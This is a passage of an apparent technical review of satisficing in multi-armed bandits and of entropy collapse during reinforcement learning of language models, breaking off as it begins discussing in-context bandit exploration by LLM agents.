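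The agent may stay on the 70% arm forever, but if someone raises the target to 75%, that arm's average is too low and the agent starts searching again.

This algorithm works only if the best arm is above the target. If none is, the agent will eventually pick at random all the time. Michel and colleagues therefore developed SAT-UCB, which also gives each arm an upper confidence bound, much like its score in UCB1. The agent chooses as follows:

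1. If any arm's average is at or above the target, choose one of those arms.
2. If none is, but some arm's upper bound reaches the target, pick at random among the arms that could still be good enough.
3. If no upper bound reaches the target, follow UCB1.

If the best arm is above the target, SAT-UCB's expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit, about 60 for the three arms. If no arm is above the target, SAT-UCB's ordinary regret grows logarithmically, as UCB1's does.

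Michel and colleagues tested SAT-UCB on 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 and a target of 0.8. Averaged over 100 runs, its satisficing regret levelled off, while the existing algorithms' regret kept growing. These algorithms included a satisficing one by Reverdy and colleagues, which did worse than the ordinary algorithm it was based on. With an unreachable target of 1, SAT-UCB did slightly worse than UCB1 at first because of its random picks, but later caught up. A simplified version without the random picks did best in the experiments, but Michel and colleagues could not prove that its satisficing regret stays bounded.

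An agent that settles once and never checks again can't have this guarantee. Suppose it tests all the arms for a fixed period and then commits to one, with a 1% chance of wrongly choosing the 50% arm. Its expected satisficing regret after committing is $0.01 \times 0.15$ per choice, or 15 lost successes in 10,000 choices and 1,500 in a million. A longer test would make the mistake less likely, but the test would have to keep lengthening as the number of choices grew. SAT-UCB avoids this problem because each use of an arm also tests it again.

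### Finding a good arm among very many

SAT-UCB has to try every arm at least once, which is impractical if there are thousands and impossible if there are infinitely many. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of tuning a cloud service so that at least 99% of requests finish within a time limit. Each combination of settings is an arm, and any combination that meets this target is good enough.

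With so many arms, some will probably be only just below the target. Ruling out an arm that is 0.01 below takes on the order of 10,000 tries, which add up to a shortfall of about 100. Ruling out one that is 0.001 below takes about a million tries, and the shortfall is about 1,000. So there is no limit to how much an algorithm that eliminates bad arms one by one can lose on a single arm.

Feng and colleagues' algorithm, SELECT, doesn't try to rule out every bad arm. It works in rounds:

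1. Run an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB1, for a set number of choices. Then pick one of those choices at random and take its arm as the candidate.
2. Try the candidate a set number of times.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound, which is its average minus a margin for uncertainty. Keep choosing the candidate and updating the bound for as long as it is at or above the target. If it falls below, start a new round with longer first and second steps.

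The first step usually produces a good candidate because an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses good arms more and more often. The second step is necessary because the algorithm may have tried the candidate only once or twice, in which case the margin would be too large for even an excellent arm to pass.

After $n$ tries, the margin is $\sqrt{4\ln n/n}$. If the ordinary algorithm is UCB1, the first two steps of round $i$ each take $4^i$ choices. The table gives the lower bound at the start of the third step for candidates whose averages match their true success rates.

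| Round | Tries of the candidate | Lower bound for the 80% arm | Lower bound for the 70% arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 50.6% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 63.5% | 53.5% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 75.1% | 65.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 77.4% | 67.4% |

With a target of 65%, SELECT will probably reject even the 80% arm until the sixth round, whose test ends after about 11,000 choices in total. It will probably not keep the 70% arm securely until the eighth round. This is very slow for three arms, though SELECT loses nothing whenever it chooses one of the two good arms.

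A strict test gets rid of bad candidates quickly. Feng and colleagues proved that once the third step begins, even a candidate just below the target lasts at most about one more choice on average.

The strict test also rejects good candidates, but the expected cost of this is limited. Once the margin is small enough compared with the gap between the best arm and the target, each round has at most a one in four chance of ending. Leaving aside slower-growing factors, the limit on a round's satisficing regret doubles from one round to the next. The expected cost of all these later rounds, measured against the first of them, is therefore at most

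$$1 + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{4}{16} + \cdots = 2.$$

This keeps the satisficing regret bounded, even with infinitely many arms in some common kinds of problem. With $K$ arms, the bound is roughly proportional to $K/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how far the best arm exceeds the target. Feng and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better across all such problems. Raising the target from 65% to 79% shrinks the gap below the 80% arm from 0.15 to 0.01, which makes the bound about 15 times larger. An ambitious target can therefore require much more exploration, even if an arm meets it.

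Feng and colleagues also tested SELECT on a pricing problem based on real avocado sales. SELECT outperformed the other algorithms whether or not the target was reachable, and when it was, SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off.

A low average loss can hide rare runs with very large losses. Feng and colleagues showed that the probability of such runs under SELECT doesn't fall as fast as they would like, and they developed a version with wider margins and rounds that grow more slowly to correct this. However, the lower bound they prove for SELECT's probability is extremely small. For a loss of at least a fourteenth of the number of choices, it is below $10^{-74}$ for 10,000 choices. The real probability could be higher, but the bound is weak evidence of a practical danger. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adapts SELECT's three steps to problems in which choices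 use up limited resources.

### When no arm reaches the target

If no arm reaches the target, SELECT never settles. It rejects one candidate after another and keeps starting longer rounds. Its ordinary regret still grows at nearly the rate guaranteed for the bandit algorithm it uses, so its average loss per choice falls towards zero as it spends more and more of its time on the best arms.

Other satisficing rules handle an impossible target much worse. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which gives each arm the score

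$$\frac{n_a}{N}\,(\bar{x}_a - S).$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried arm $a$, $N$ is the total number of choices, $\bar{x}_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $S$ is the target. The agent always chooses the arm with the highest score. The table shows the arms' scores under two targets for an agent that has mostly chosen the 70% arm.

| Arm | Share of past choices | Score with a 65% target | Score with an 85% target |
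|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | −0.045 | −0.105 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.030 | −0.090 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.015 | −0.005 |

With a target of 65%, the agent stays on the 70% arm because it has used that arm so often. With a target of 85%, every arm falls short. An arm's score is then less negative if it has a small share of past choices, so the agent switches to the 80% arm. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to findings that animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they get less than they need and reliable ones when they get enough.

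If the target is 85%, even an arm that succeeds 80% of the time can't meet it. That arm's score falls as the agent uses it, until another arm has the highest score. The agent therefore keeps switching, choosing the 80% arm about 68% of the time, the 70% arm about 23% and the 50% arm about 10%. However much it learns about the arms, it continues to get about 0.05 fewer successes per choice than if it always chose the 80% arm.

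Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations with eight arms, whose success rates they drew at random between 0 and 1. They first set the target halfway between the two best success rates, so that only the best arm met it. The rule then had lower regret than the simplified version of SAT-UCB, but setting this target requires already knowing the two best success rates. With a target of 100%, the rule's regret grew in proportion to the number of choices.

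They then tested a version that lowers an unreachable target as evidence comes in. It sets the target above the best average so far, and the gap shrinks as the agent gathers evidence against the other arms. With only two arms, averaging 80% and 70%, the target is about 93% after 20 tries of the worse arm and about 80.6% after 100. In the simulations with an initial target of 100%, this version had lower regret than both the fixed-target rule and the simplified SAT-UCB.

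The adjusted target always stays above the best average, so the agent is never satisfied. Working through the formula for two arms shows that the agent returns to the worse arm whenever

$$n_b\, d + \ln n_b < \ln n_g,$$

where $n_g$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of tries of the better and worse arms, and $d$ is the divergence between their averages. The number of tries of the worse arm therefore grows at about the Lai-Robbins rate. By lowering its target in this way, the agent behaves like one that is looking for the best arm. Shinriki and colleagues have shown the benefit only in simulations, since the existing proof that the rule's regret is finite assumes a fixed target between the two best arms.

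The rule can also be rewritten to give each arm an estimated reward between its observed average and the target. The estimate for an abandoned arm drifts back towards the target, although the agent keeps all its data. Once the agent has a satisfactory arm, this drift doesn't make it explore again, unlike the similar-looking forgetting in sliding-window algorithms. If an abandoned arm's average was below the target, its estimate can never rise above the target, so it stays below the satisfactory arm's estimate.

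### Settling for nearly the best

An agent can avoid setting an unreachable target by aiming for a reward within a certain distance of the best arm's. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows how much this can help when there are too many arms to try. In its example, each arm's reward is fixed, so the agent learns it after one try. The rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with a huge number of arms the best reward is almost exactly 1.

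They compare two versions of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. Before each choice, the agent draws one plausible value for every arm from its current beliefs, then chooses the arm with the highest value. The agent explores because an arm it knows little about can get a high value by luck. As evidence accumulates, the drawn values stay closer to the true averages and the agent explores less.

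With very many arms, this takes far too long. Suppose there are 1,000 arms and the agent has tried ten, the best of which gave a reward of 0.95. The drawn value for each of the other 990 arms is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so at least one will almost certainly be above 0.95, and the agent will try a new arm. With infinitely many arms, it never repeats one, however good it was.

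Each new arm gives an average reward of 0.5, so the agent loses 0.5 per choice compared with the best arm. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total expected regret is $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$.

The satisficing version settles on the first arm that pays at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. It takes $1/\varepsilon$ tries on average to find one. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, its expected regret is

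$$R = \frac{\frac{1-\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the expected loss from trying an arm and rejecting it, and the second is the expected loss from accepting one and keeping it forever. The denominator accounts for the search starting again after each rejection.

| Tolerance | Average number of tries | Expected regret with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
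|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25.5 |

Russo and Van Roy proved that with a suitable tolerance the regret is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 10 here. A tolerance of 0.01 makes the agent search too long, and a tolerance of 0.5 makes it accept arms with too low a reward. The best tolerance is about 0.09, because the Gittins index of an untried arm is about 0.91. Settling for the first arm whose reward is at least that high is optimal, so satisficing is an optimal strategy here, as it was for identical boxes with an opening cost.

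Settling is also faster because the agent needs less information. Identifying the best of a million arms takes about 20 bits, and more as arms are added. Identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, however many arms there are.

The same idea works with noisy rewards. The agent draws plausible values as before, but it goes through the arms in a fixed order and chooses the first one whose drawn value meets the threshold. If an arm starts to look worse, its drawn values fall below the threshold more often, and the agent tries others.

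Russo and Van Roy also describe a website choosing among an enormous number of advertisements. Each advertisement has known features, such as a picture of a celebrity, and some appeal of its own. An agent that considers only the features may settle on a bad advertisement, while one that looks for the best advertisement will never finish. Their agent aims for the first advertisement that has the best features and enough appeal of its own, so it can use what it learns about features to judge advertisements it hasn't tried.

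However, as Feng and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that the agent knows how far its target is below the best reward. The agent knows this in the many-armed example because the best arm's reward is almost exactly 1. But someone tuning a cloud service may know that 99% is good enough without knowing the best achievable result.

An agent can also decide for itself what counts as a satisfactory action. In Arumugam and Van Roy's *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), it uses its current beliefs to weigh how much reward an action would lose against how much information it would need to identify that action. The method is based on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy.

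### Longer tasks

Outside bandit problems, each action also affects which state the agent reaches next. Arumugam and Van Roy's *Deciding What to Model* (2022) extended their theory to this case by having the agent learn a simplified model of its environment. But the agent then had to plan with that model, which is impractical in large environments.

*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) removed the planning step. It built on an existing method that applies Thompson sampling to neural networks. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one plausible estimate of the long-term value of every action in every state. Until the episode ends, it takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state it reaches.

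Their satisficing agent draws many such estimates and looks for an action that does well across them. In each state $s$, it chooses a target action $\tilde{A}$ to minimise

$$I(Q^*;\tilde{A}) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\tilde{A})\right)^2\right].$$

$Q^*$ stands for the true action values, which the agent doesn't know. The first term is the amount of information about them that the agent needs to pick the target action. The second is the expected squared loss from taking that action instead of the best one, multiplied by a weight $\beta$.

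For example, suppose an agent knows that one action is worth 0.7. Of two others, one is worth 0.8 and the other 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Finding the best action requires one bit of information, while choosing the first requires none and loses only 0.1. An agent with a low $\beta$ therefore settles for 0.7, while one with a very high $\beta$ finds out which action is worth 0.8.

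Arumugam and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. One was an empty room with a single goal, and another was a corridor with several goals that paid more the farther they were from the start. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps and found that, depending on $\beta$, agents ranged from settling for modest rewards to looking for the best ones.

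In a third test, the agent started where three rivers met and could swim up any of them. The river with the strongest current had the largest reward at its end. With some values of $\beta$, the agent settled for a smaller reward up an easier river. It still had to explore persistently to get there, because random movements are unlikely to take a swimmer far against a current. At one value of $\beta$, the agent learned the best behaviour faster than an agent using ordinary Thompson sampling, so considering how much information it has to gather can help even an agent that ends up with the best reward.

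This agent settles when identifying a better action would take too much information for the reward it might add. The programmer sets that trade-off through $\beta$ rather than giving the agent a target score. Arumugam and colleagues had no general way to choose $\beta$, so it has to be tuned for each problem. Their method also takes more computation at every step than ordinary Thompson sampling. They ran only eight trials per agent in the empty room and three in the corridor, and left large-scale tests to future work.

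## Does reinforcement learning make language models explore less as their scores rise?

Reinforcement learning usually makes language models explore less as their scores rise, unless someone adjusts the training to prevent it. Policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, falls as a side effect of reinforcing successful answers, often while the model still fails many questions. The common training methods have no rule that ends exploration at a satisfactory score. Separately, the model stops learning from a question once all its attempts at that question succeed.

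### Training with automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its core idea as replacing human feedback with objective criteria. For a mathematics question, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for a coding task, it runs tests. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

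The model writes several answers to the same question, choosing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its current probabilities. The program gives each answer an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes the advantage of answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards of the whole group:

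$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

With seven of eight answers correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, discarded both kinds of group from their training.

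A model that answers a question correctly half the time will get all eight answers right in only 0.4% of groups. This rises to 43% of groups at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%. So the training signal fades as the model masters a question. In this respect a correct answer works like a target, because the checker can't give any solution a higher score, however elegant it is.

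When the advantages for a question are all zero, though, the model's probabilities for that question change only through training on other questions, so the zero advantages don't themselves make its answers less varied.

The signal can also disappear because the model's attempts have already lost their variety. If the model uses the same wrong method 99% of the time, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes anything else is less than 8%. In the other 92% of groups, all eight attempts fail and the model learns nothing from them. Giving a collapsed model harder questions may therefore not make it explore again, even though its score is very low.

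### Why reinforcing success reduces variety

Suppose a model answers a question correctly by a common method 60% of the time and by a rare method 10% of the time. The other 30% of its answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.7, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7.

Assume that the model has a separate score, or logit, for each of the three options, and that each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Basic policy gradient training changes each logit, on average, in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage. The probability is a factor because the model gets feedback on an option only when it tries that option. The table shows one large update.

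| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 60% | +0.18 | 67.5% |
| Rare correct method | 10% | +0.03 | 9.7% |
| Wrong answer | 30% | −0.21 | 22.8% |

The success rate rises from 70% to 77%, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83. The rare method becomes slightly less likely even though it always works, because the common method gains so much more. If only the rare method works on some harder question, the model is now less likely to find it.

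For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big),$$

where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the logit of option $a$ and the covariance measures whether likely options gain more than unlikely ones. Rewarding a likely answer or punishing an unlikely one lowers entropy. Rewarding an unlikely answer or punishing a likely one raises it. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out, training would flatten the model's probabilities if its unlikely answers were the correct ones.

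The likely answers are usually the correct ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found the same tendency in a 4-billion-parameter model, which was consistently more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This tendency is why entropy falls under GRPO even though the positive and negative advantages in each group sum to zero.

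Entropy can fall very fast. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. They estimated each token's contribution and found that, in those first 50 steps, the tokens that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it. The entropy curve looked much the same whether they made eight updates from each batch of answers or only one. However, in their main experiments the single updates used a learning rate almost three times as high, which may hide a difference.

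### How closely entropy tracks performance

To look for a general relation between entropy and accuracy, Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. When nothing was done to preserve entropy, it fell towards zero in every run, while accuracy on validation questions rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 steps, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps, and more than 90% of each had come by step 800.

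A simple formula fitted these curves closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Here $R$ is validation performance, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are coefficients that depend on the model and the training data. If $a$ is 20 percentage points and $b$ is 70, for example, the formula gives an accuracy of 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 47.9% at 0.1 and 50% at zero.

At zero entropy the formula reduces to $R = b - a$. Cui and colleagues interpret this value as a ceiling, since a model with no entropy left can't gain accuracy by reducing it further. They also propose estimating the coefficients early in training to predict a run's final performance.

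A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains. Both quantities change steadily during training, so plotting one against the other would produce a smooth curve even if a third factor caused both changes. The formula also describes only runs in which nobody intervened.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy bonus to the objective whenever entropy was below its level before training, and strengthened the bonus for as long as entropy stayed low. (Soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature in a similar way.) Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, which had levelled off early.

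This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, but it shows that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy. The ceiling therefore comes from ordinary training rather than from the model.

High entropy doesn't guarantee good results either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that methods with higher entropy were not always more accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where the best method scored 77.2%.

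Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and found that the relation between entropy and accuracy depended on the test. On a coding benchmark, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The correlation was +0.42 on AIME 2024 and weak on most other tests.

When a model loses entropy may matter more than how much it has at the end. In Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues' *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), total entropy over training predicted test accuracy better than final entropy did. Runs with low entropy throughout did worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. This makes sense if entropy helps mainly by letting the model discover things while it still has time to learn from them.

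When entropy collapse stops a model from varying its answers, the model may also look more certain without being better at judging whether it is right. After GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed. The problem was worse in runs where entropy fell further.

### Telling convergence from collapse

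If some loss of entropy is normal, a programmer needs to know when it has gone too far. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Long-MDR* while training a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images. The agent could use tools for up to 75 rounds per task, and a second model scored its final answer from 0 to 1.

Small losses of variety add up over so many rounds. If an agent makes its usual choice 95% of the time at each of 75 rounds, it will follow its usual path from start to finish in only 2% of attempts. If it makes the usual choice 99% of the time, it will repeat that entire path in 47% of attempts.

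Tai and colleagues regard falling entropy as healthy when the agent is becoming confident in behaviour that works. They diagnose premature collapse when entropy falls sharply while the outcome score stays flat. If $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are the average entropy and score over the last $w$ updates, the test is

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a,$$

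where $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are thresholds. Both conditions have to hold for several checks in a row.

The program then restores the last saved version of the model from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This restart keeps most of what the agent has learned. In the reported run, the program went back to step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent did better on validation questions than it had after step 20 the first time, reaching 42.3% at step 25.

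The evidence for this remedy is thin. Tai and colleagues show only one rescue, which changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, and they don't compare it with a restart that changed only one. The 42.3% also comes from an evaluation that allowed 75 rounds of tool use. In a separate evaluation limited to 50 rounds, the agent scored 35.7% on the same benchmark.

The test can also raise false alarms. An agent that has reached its best possible score may still meet both conditions, a flat score and falling entropy, because training keeps favouring its usual methods over equally good ones. The program can determine whether a better strategy exists only by restoring the variety and training again. This is slow here, since generating the attempts took an average of 25 minutes per step after the first five steps.

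Tai and colleagues' rule has no fixed target score, so training continues until the score reaches a new plateau. If 35% were good enough, there would be no need to intervene when an agent levelled off at 36%, regardless of its entropy.

### Keeping entropy from collapsing

Many remedies change clipping, the part of training that keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. GRPO divides each token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio passes a limit, usually 0.8 or 1.2, in the direction indicated by the advantage, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. A useful token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to only about 1.2% before the upper limit applies, whereas a token at 80% can rise to 96%.

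A 2025 method called DAPO introduced clip-higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. This lets rare tokens in successful answers gain more probability from each batch. Xu and colleagues confirmed that most of the updates blocked by the upper limit would have raised entropy. Jin and colleagues found that clip-higher prevented entropy from collapsing and even increased it, while loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse.

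Clipping can change entropy even when the model isn't learning anything useful. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed training with random rewards and proved that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Petrenko and colleagues traced another part of the decline in entropy to rounding. A common 16-bit number format makes the computed probability ratio slightly too high on average, so rare useful tokens hit the upper limit too soon.

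Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes in their probabilities. *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods in the training software verl, gives their results on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average, 7B model | Average, 32B model | AIME 2024, 32B model |
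|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |

The gains are much larger for the 32-billion-parameter model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so KL-Cov's advantage on it amounts to four or five problems. The differences for the smaller model are too small to rank the two new methods. The plain means of the seven scores differ slightly from the published averages and would put Clip-Cov slightly ahead of KL-Cov.

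Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, and it almost never gave a final answer in the required format. Nearly all its attempts then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and the model did not recover.

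Other methods balance the updates directly. Xu and colleagues' program estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the total reduction is $D$ and the total increase is $U$, it calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U},$$

multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$, and multiplies the others by $1-\lambda$. With $D = 3$ and $U = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. Xu and colleagues report the best final performance among the methods they compared, on two models and six mathematics benchmarks.

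Petrenko and colleagues developed two methods for steering entropy toward a chosen level. REPO changes the advantages, and ADAPO adjusts the clipping limits during training. Their most striking scores, 79% and 71% on the two test sets of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, came from correcting the numerical errors alone. The new methods helped most when training used each batch for several updates. Models trained with them were also better able to keep learning in a new environment, an ability that an agent settled on one approach needs when its task changes.

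Entrocraft, a method from Li and colleagues, lets the programmer set the whole entropy curve in advance. When entropy is below the chosen range, the method trains only on the failed answers, so if seven of eight answers were correct, it would use only the wrong one. When entropy is too high, it trains only on the successful answers. The best curve they found starts high and falls in a straight line to a slightly lower level. This is annealing again, since the schedule depends on the number of training steps and not the score.

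With Entrocraft, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way, and training kept producing gains for up to four times as long. Entrocraft and KL-Cov were tested on different models and against different baselines, so their results can't show which method is better.

### When entropy gets too high

More randomness can leave a model with almost no successes to learn from. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer. A 1,000-token answer then has a 37% chance of avoiding such a mistake. If the chance of a mistake per token rises to 0.5%, the answer's chance of avoiding one falls below 1%, even though the model's entropy has barely changed.

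A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune. Jin and colleagues note that a small bonus has no effect, while a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. Xu and colleagues note that the bonus raises entropy everywhere, even where high certainty is justified, and can outweigh the reward.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this failure entropy explosion and describes a case that resulted from fixing the opposite failure, entropy collapse. The fix, clip-higher, kept an 8-billion-parameter model from collapsing, but its performance still stalled later. Early in training, the model was uncertain around a variety of words, such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, these had narrowed to stock connectives such as "so" and "let". The model's output was still quite random, but less of that randomness went into considering different approaches.

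The proposed remedy replaces the group's mean reward with a quantile, a value that a chosen share of the rewards do not exceed. The median is one such quantile. If seven of eight answers are correct, the median reward is 1, so only the wrong answer has a nonzero advantage and the correct ones are not reinforced. If one of eight is correct, the median is 0, and only the correct answer has a nonzero advantage. Training therefore stops reinforcing a method that already works most of the time, but still reinforces a rare success on a hard question.

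Programmers may have to correct both failures in the same project. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The second and third versions of the training had the opposite problem, and clip-higher alone was not enough in the fourth. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts.

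### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

A model that explores less may also be able to solve fewer problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for random restarts.

Suppose a test has two questions, and training makes the model much better at the first but eliminates its occasional successes on the second.

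| Model | Success rate on first question | Success rate on second question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the original is better for a programmer who can generate 64 answers and test them all.

Petrenko and colleagues cite Yue and others (2025) among the researchers who found this pattern in real models, where GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. Yue and others found that the original models overtook the trained ones when $k$ was large. They concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

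*ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, reached a different conclusion. The study trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy, and periodically reset that copy. It reported that the trained model did better on many pass@k tests and solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt.

Both findings can be correct. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@64 is 0.6%, so the problem will look unsolvable in most tests. Eight attempts during training have a 0.08% chance of producing a success. If training returns to the problem 1,000 times, with eight attempts each time, the chance rises to 55%, as long as the model's success rate doesn't fall in the meantime. Long training can therefore find very rare solutions and reinforce them, whereas a model whose entropy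 collapses in the first 50 steps may never produce them.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how rare a solution must be before we say that the original model couldn't find it. At large $k$, pass@k can also count lucky guesses as successes. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 6% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 64 attempts, and a 63% chance in 1,000.

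Later work mostly supports a link between entropy and pass@k in mathematics. Jin and colleagues found positive correlations of 0.13 to 0.59 between entropy and pass@64 on all five of their mathematics benchmarks, but negative correlations for coding and instruction following. When they made more updates from each batch, the model earned higher rewards in training but its average pass@64 fell. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model that was most accurate with a single answer on MATH500 had a pass@64 of 92.6%, slightly below the 94.0% of a model trained with KL-Cov.

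Li and colleagues report that Entrocraft raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 by 50% over ordinary reinforcement learning. This shows that the training method can preserve or recover a lot of variety. But the comparison is with another trained model, so it doesn't show whether Entrocraft added solutions the original model lacked or only lost fewer of those it had.

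## Do language-model agents keep testing alternatives over repeated choices?

A language model in use may have to learn by trial and error even though its weights no longer change. When given bandit problems, many models settle on one arm after a few choices, even if it is sometimes a poor arm, and never go back to the best one. Careful prompts reduce this. Training on bandit problems raises average reward, but it can also make models more likely to abandon the best arm early. The evidence suggests that models stop exploring more because they handle uncertainty poorly than because they are satisfied with a good result, though most of the experiments can't fully separate the two explanations.

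### Putting a bandit problem into text

The experimenter's program sends the model a text that describes the arms and lists the total number of choices and the results so far. The model replies with the name of an arm. The program then draws a reward at random, adds it to the record and sends the updated text. This text is the model's only record of earlier choices, and a run of 100 choices takes 100 separate queries.

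Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, varied five features of this text:

- The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The text either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or left this out.
- The record either listed every result or gave each arm's number of tries and average reward.
- The model either named one arm or gave a probability for each.
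- The model either answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

This gives 32 possible prompts. Their main problem had five arms, one that succeeded 60% of the time and four that succeeded 40%. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly with output randomness set to zero, so any exploration had to come from how the model used the record.

### Measuring what averages hide

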